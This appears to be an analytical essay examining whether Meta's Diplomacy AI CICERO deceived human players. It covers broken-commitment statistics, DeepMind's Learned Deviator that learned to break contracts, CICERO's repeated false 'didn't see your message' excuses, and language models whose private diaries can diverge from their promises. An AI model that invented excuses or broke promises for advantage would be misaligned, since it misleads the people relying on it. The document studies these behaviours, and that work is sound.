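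The excuse also had no obvious connection to CICERO's plans. It didn't mention any units or territories, so the intent gave the language model little guidance about it. It probably wouldn't have changed the player's predicted orders much, so the filter that scored consequences was unlikely to favour it. Imitation therefore better explains why CICERO wrote it, though the message could still have misled the player. Under Park and colleagues' definition, the message would count as deception only as part of a pattern, such as CICERO regularly gaining trust by inventing a human life.

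In their 2023 paper, Park and colleagues call the message a "bald-faced lie". Philosophers usually use this term for a lie that isn't intended to deceive anyone, such as when a student denies cheating to a dean who already knows about it. Park and colleagues mean nearly the opposite, since they think the message may have worked because the player believed it. In the *Patterns* version, they instead accuse CICERO of telling "outright falsehoods", which fits the evidence better because it doesn't imply intent.

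### Whether such a brief plan can be sincere

CICERO's makers defend it by saying that it meant its promises when it made them. A critic on LessWrong replies that this standard is too weak, and compares two prospective housemates who let you down. The first deceives you by letting you believe that you will live together after already signing for another flat. The second really wants to live with you when you both sign the lease, but changes plans a week later after getting a dream job in another city.

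CICERO's makers want us to see it as someone who made a promise sincerely and later changed their mind. The critic objects that we expect an intention to have some stability. If someone said they would live with you, but sincerely intended to only while saying so and intended something else a few seconds later, we wouldn't normally say they had ever intended to.

The makers could answer that recalculating a plan is different from abandoning it. CICERO may have reached the same plan most of the time, and a good negotiator responds to new information. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on how often the plans changed, which the published averages don't show.

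The objection also weakens Park and colleagues' claim that CICERO's deception was premeditated. Premeditation requires a plan that lasts from the plotting to the betrayal. If CICERO's plans were too unstable for its promises to be sincere, they were probably too unstable for premeditated deception as well. CICERO did have a stable goal, to get a high score, but every player knew that their opponents wanted that.

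The critic also argues that people who change their minds should tell those relying on them. A considerate person who accepts the job tells you immediately, so that you can look for someone else. If they say nothing for weeks, they have treated you badly, even if they were sincere when they signed the lease. Nothing in CICERO's design made it warn its allies when its plans changed.

A promise that was sincere when CICERO sent it could still mislead an ally for the rest of the turn if CICERO changed its plan and said nothing. There is a good reason to excuse that silence as a move in the game, though not to call it honest. As CICERO's makers can fairly point out, Diplomacy players don't expect advance notice of an attack, and giving it would often ruin the attack.

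## How often CICERO broke its word, and whether it learned to deceive

Park and colleagues picked striking exchanges from CICERO's games but did not report how often such exchanges occurred. A handful of misleading messages could come from a habitual liar, or from a player who sends thousands of messages and rarely misleads anyone. Telling these apart requires counting such messages, as a team led by Wichayaporn Wongkamjan at the University of Maryland did for *More Victories, Less Cooperation*.

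### Counting broken commitments

The team ran 24 new games, each with two to four people and copies of CICERO in the other seats. Across all the games, people filled 69 seats and CICERO filled 99, and they sent 27,665 messages in total. The players came from Diplomacy forums and had ten minutes per turn. Unlike the people in Meta's trial, they knew they were playing against a bot, but not which opponents were bots.

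To find broken commitments, a program translated each message into a formal notation that records who will do what. It then extracted any move the sender had promised or agreed to and checked whether that move appeared in the sender's final orders. If it didn't, the message counted as a broken commitment.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate | Messages the human recipient thought were lies |
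|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to humans | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 14.4% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% | – |
| Humans to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | – |
| Humans to humans | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 7.1% |

Per message, CICERO broke its word to people about half as often as people did to each other. But it also sent about twice as many messages, roughly 205 per seat in each game compared with 107 for a person. The number of broken commitments per seat in each game was therefore nearly the same, about 1.3 for CICERO and 1.4 for a person. The best denominator would be the number of promises, since the per-message rate also counts messages that promise nothing, such as greetings, but the study doesn't give that number.

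The program also made many mistakes. In a test on 4,792 messages, experts judged 28 to be deceptive. The program flagged 39, including 20 of those 28, which gave it a precision of 0.51 (about half of what it flagged was right) and a recall of 0.71 (it found about seven in ten of the cases the experts identified). If these errors affected all senders equally, CICERO's true rate towards people would be nearer 0.55%, and the comparison with humans would still hold. But the errors may have affected senders unequally, because the program sometimes invented moves when it read short replies such as "Sure", and we don't know whether people and CICERO used these equally often.

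It also looked only for promises about particular moves. In one game, the human playing Italy lied when agreeing to an alliance with CICERO, which was playing Turkey, but the message named no move that the program could check. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted 842 lies from an earlier set of human games and found that only 286 were about moves. The others included false excuses and feigned loyalty. A count like the one above therefore misses most human lies and an unknown share of any misleading statements CICERO made.

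People thought that CICERO lied twice as often as other humans did, but their suspicions are poor evidence. They marked 45 of their own messages to other people as lies. The recipients suspected 162 messages in all, including only five of those lies, so their suspicions were right about 3% of the time. Knowing about the bot probably also affected how people read its messages. By the end of a game, most could tell which players were CICERO, and they lied in about 5% of their messages to it, compared with 2% of their messages to other people.

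### Broken promises that were not lies

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* counts an unannounced change of plan as deception. In its example, Germany agrees to move to Sweden but moves to Denmark instead, to defend itself against France, without telling England. The researchers accept that Germany may not have meant to deceive anyone, but they count the case because England might have acted on the agreement. This is a sensible way to measure how reliable a player is, but it doesn't show whether the player meant its promises. The formula would count Germany's promise as broken even if Germany had warned England in time.

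Experts judged 16 of 1,611 messages sent by human players to be deceptive, but the senders had marked only three of those 16 as lies. In one case, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as truthful and then moved into Burgundy. France may have meant the promise and then changed its mind, which is a simpler explanation than mislabelling.

If CICERO's 53 broken commitments to people were like these, most resulted from changes of plan. The study came close to testing this but didn't. Before each negotiation, the team logged CICERO's intents and asked the human players for their planned moves, to measure persuasion. But a plan recorded before the negotiation doesn't show what CICERO was planning when it made a promise several minutes later.

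In *It Takes Two to Lie*, players in 12 games marked about 5% of their 17,289 messages as lies. This rate is hard to compare with CICERO's 0.76%, because it is based on what senders meant, on any subject, while CICERO's is based on moves that didn't happen. The players also had a small incentive to lie, because whoever told the most successful lies in a game won $10.

Honesty can also be defined as keeping agreements, as János Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind did in a 2022 paper in *Nature Communications*. DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* summarises the paper. Their agents made formal contracts about their next moves instead of chatting, so anyone could see which agent had broken a contract without knowing its intentions. By this standard, a change of plan that breaks an agreement is dishonest, however good the reason.

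The DeepMind experiments also show how an agent can learn to break promises when training rewards it. Agents that were free to break contracts easily beat agents that always kept them. The researchers then added agents that punished contract-breakers by working to lower their scores, and let a "Learned Deviator" adapt to these punishers over many games. It came to honour more than 99.7% of its contracts and broke the rest mostly late in the game, when the immediate gain was large and the victim could do little in return. The researchers gave this agent the ability to break contracts, but it learned from its results when breaking them was to its advantage.

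### What CICERO's training rewarded

No part of CICERO's training worked like this. Its language model and strategic planner were trained separately on different data, and only the planner learned from playing games.

The language model learned by imitating human messages, including lies, whether or not the sender went on to win. Bakhtin and colleagues also set it to write like players in roughly the top 20% by rating, who presumably include some skilled liars. So it learned how people word deceptive messages, just as it learned how they greet each other.

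The planner relied on a value function, a neural network that estimates each player's final score from the board. Human games alone were not enough to train it well. There were only about 100,000 final results, and a final result says little about any single position along the way. The team therefore had the system play against copies of itself. On each turn it worked out a likely set of orders for all seven players, keeping these close to human habits, and looked one turn ahead. Training then moved the value V(s) of the current position s towards

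Σ_a π(a) · V(f(s, a))

Here a is a set of orders for all the players, π(a) is its probability, and f(s, a) is the position that results. A position's value is the average value of the positions it could lead to, weighted by their probability.

This calculation does not include messages. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that simulating conversations during self-play would have taken an enormous amount of computation, so they used records of human moves, which already reflect the deals people make in private. CICERO earned its training rewards in games without messages, so it was never rewarded for sending a false message.

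Self-play could still reward misleading moves. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on CICERO, gives an example from Diplodocus, a related Meta system that plays Diplomacy without talking. Playing Italy, Diplodocus entered one of Zijlstra's home centres in Austria, then repeatedly supported Austrian units when this served no tactical purpose. Zijlstra took the support as an offer of friendship and left Austria slightly exposed, and Diplodocus "immediately launched a crippling attack". Here too, the support may have fitted the system's plans until the opening appeared. Still, a system can mislead people through its moves without having learned anything about language.

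### How a useful falsehood could get through

The value function did affect CICERO's messages during play, through the filter that scored drafts by how the recipient would probably react. This filter could favour a false reassurance before an attack and drop a falsehood that would spoil a useful alliance. Over many messages, it could let through a larger share of the falsehoods that helped CICERO than of those that hurt it. This is an inference from the published design, and Bakhtin and colleagues don't report testing it. The effect was probably small, because the filter seldom acted and only weakly favoured the highest-scoring drafts.

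The falsehoods most likely to survive were those that the other filters weren't looking for, such as false claims about the past.

Zijlstra describes a habit that fits this. When CICERO was about to do something an ally would dislike, it often stopped answering them, because the strategic filter had rejected every honest draft. At the start of the next turn, it would quite often write something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time", and add that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes that this came from the training data, where people often write such things after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well as long as CICERO didn't use it repeatedly on the same player, and the ally would often forgive the "mistake" and keep cooperating.

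Some details of this account are uncertain. In the published design, the strategic filter discarded only the worst three of eight drafts, so it couldn't have blocked all of them by itself. Either other filters removed the rest, or the system Zijlstra remembers worked differently. Zijlstra also doesn't say how many times this happened. Even so, this is better evidence for Park and colleagues than the excuse about a girlfriend. The statement was false, CICERO made it repeatedly, and it brought back allies whom CICERO had just let down, so it is probably deception under their effect-based definition.

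*AI Finds A Way* treats this deception as a strategy that reinforcement learning discovered, which overstates the role of that training. The excuse came from imitating people, and the silence before it came from filters that engineers had added. Nothing in training taught CICERO that the two worked well together. It is fair to say that CICERO learned deceptive language from human players, and that its design sometimes let this language through when it was useful. But Park and colleagues present CICERO as a system that learned to deceive, and readers may well imagine something closer to DeepMind's Learned Deviator, whose training did reward well-timed betrayal.

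### Whether deception helped it win

Park and colleagues also suggest that CICERO's deceptions helped it win. The most direct evidence on the value of its messages comes from 180 games that the Maryland team ran between copies of CICERO. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages and the other four played without messages. Depending on the game, the three exchanged ordinary English, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games.

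In the best of these conditions, messages about moves, players gained 0.2 more supply centres than with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 more. Meaningful messages therefore made no detectable difference, so the deceptive ones among them are unlikely to have added much.

That conclusion may hold only for games between bots. CICERO's planner was built to discount promises that looked too good to be true, so copies of CICERO are hard to persuade. Talking mattered a great deal when Bakhtin and colleagues tested CICERO against six agents that simply imitated human players. CICERO scored 32.0% when it could talk and 13.7% when it couldn't, while an average player would score 14.3%. A version that sent about four times as many messages scored 50.4%.

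However, the number of messages CICERO sent seemed to matter much more than their content. A version with no intents and no filters scored 35.5%, slightly more than the full system, so removing these checks on its honesty had no clear effect on its score. The imitation agents were easier than people to win over with a large number of messages. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the agents had learned to associate lots of friendly messages with friendship, so anyone who wrote to them often enough could exploit them.

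The games against people give only indirect evidence. Copies of CICERO held 59% of the seats, so they would have won about 14 of the 24 games by chance, but they won 20. Their opponents knew about the bot and often distrusted it. When CICERO suggested a move that a person hadn't planned, the person adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people. Since CICERO won while persuading people so rarely, it probably won mainly through good moves. A false excuse may still have rescued a particular alliance, as Zijlstra describes, but none of these experiments varied CICERO's honesty in games against people, so we can't tell from them how many wins it owed to deception.

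### Players that write down their plans

Since 2025, researchers have also had general-purpose language models play Diplomacy without special training for it. These models can keep private notes, which researchers can compare with the models' messages to other players.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built a system that lets almost any language model play the full game and gives each model a private strategic diary. To measure reliability, they tested four models from 2025, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the clearest promise in France's messages, and another judged whether France's next orders kept it. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%, with Qwen3 and Mistral Small in between.

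These rates are far above CICERO's 0.76%, but they are shares of promises, while CICERO's figure is a share of all messages. They also include some promises that models broke by getting an order wrong, without meaning to betray anyone. The models broke between 66% and 76% of their promises to support another player's unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as an emerging sense of strategic cost, since the models kept the promises that restricted them least. But staying neutral is also easier than writing a correct support order, and in the main benchmark the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

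The diaries might help to separate these cases, but the promise study compared only messages and orders. The North Sea case lacks evidence such as a diary entry planning to attack England, written just before the promise to protect it. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes private logs as a way to "directly observe" the arguments that models make to themselves before they act.

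Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, assigned nine models a publicly announced move in simple games, then let them choose their actual move privately. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases. GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 of these departures and rated how aware of the broken promise each model seemed. Most of the models usually broke the promise without writing anything to show they had noticed. Shi and colleagues think this looks more like "unreflective payoff optimization" than deliberate deception. But the researchers had chosen the announcements, so the models may not have treated them as their own promises. A model may also have taken a promise into account without mentioning it.

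A diary is also a weaker record than CICERO's intent, which directly determined its orders. A diary is more text from the same model, which may write one plan and follow another, or write down a respectable reason for a move it would have made anyway. Researchers could test for this by editing the diary before the model writes its messages and orders. If deleting the planned attack on England changes neither the promise nor the attack, the entry didn't produce them.
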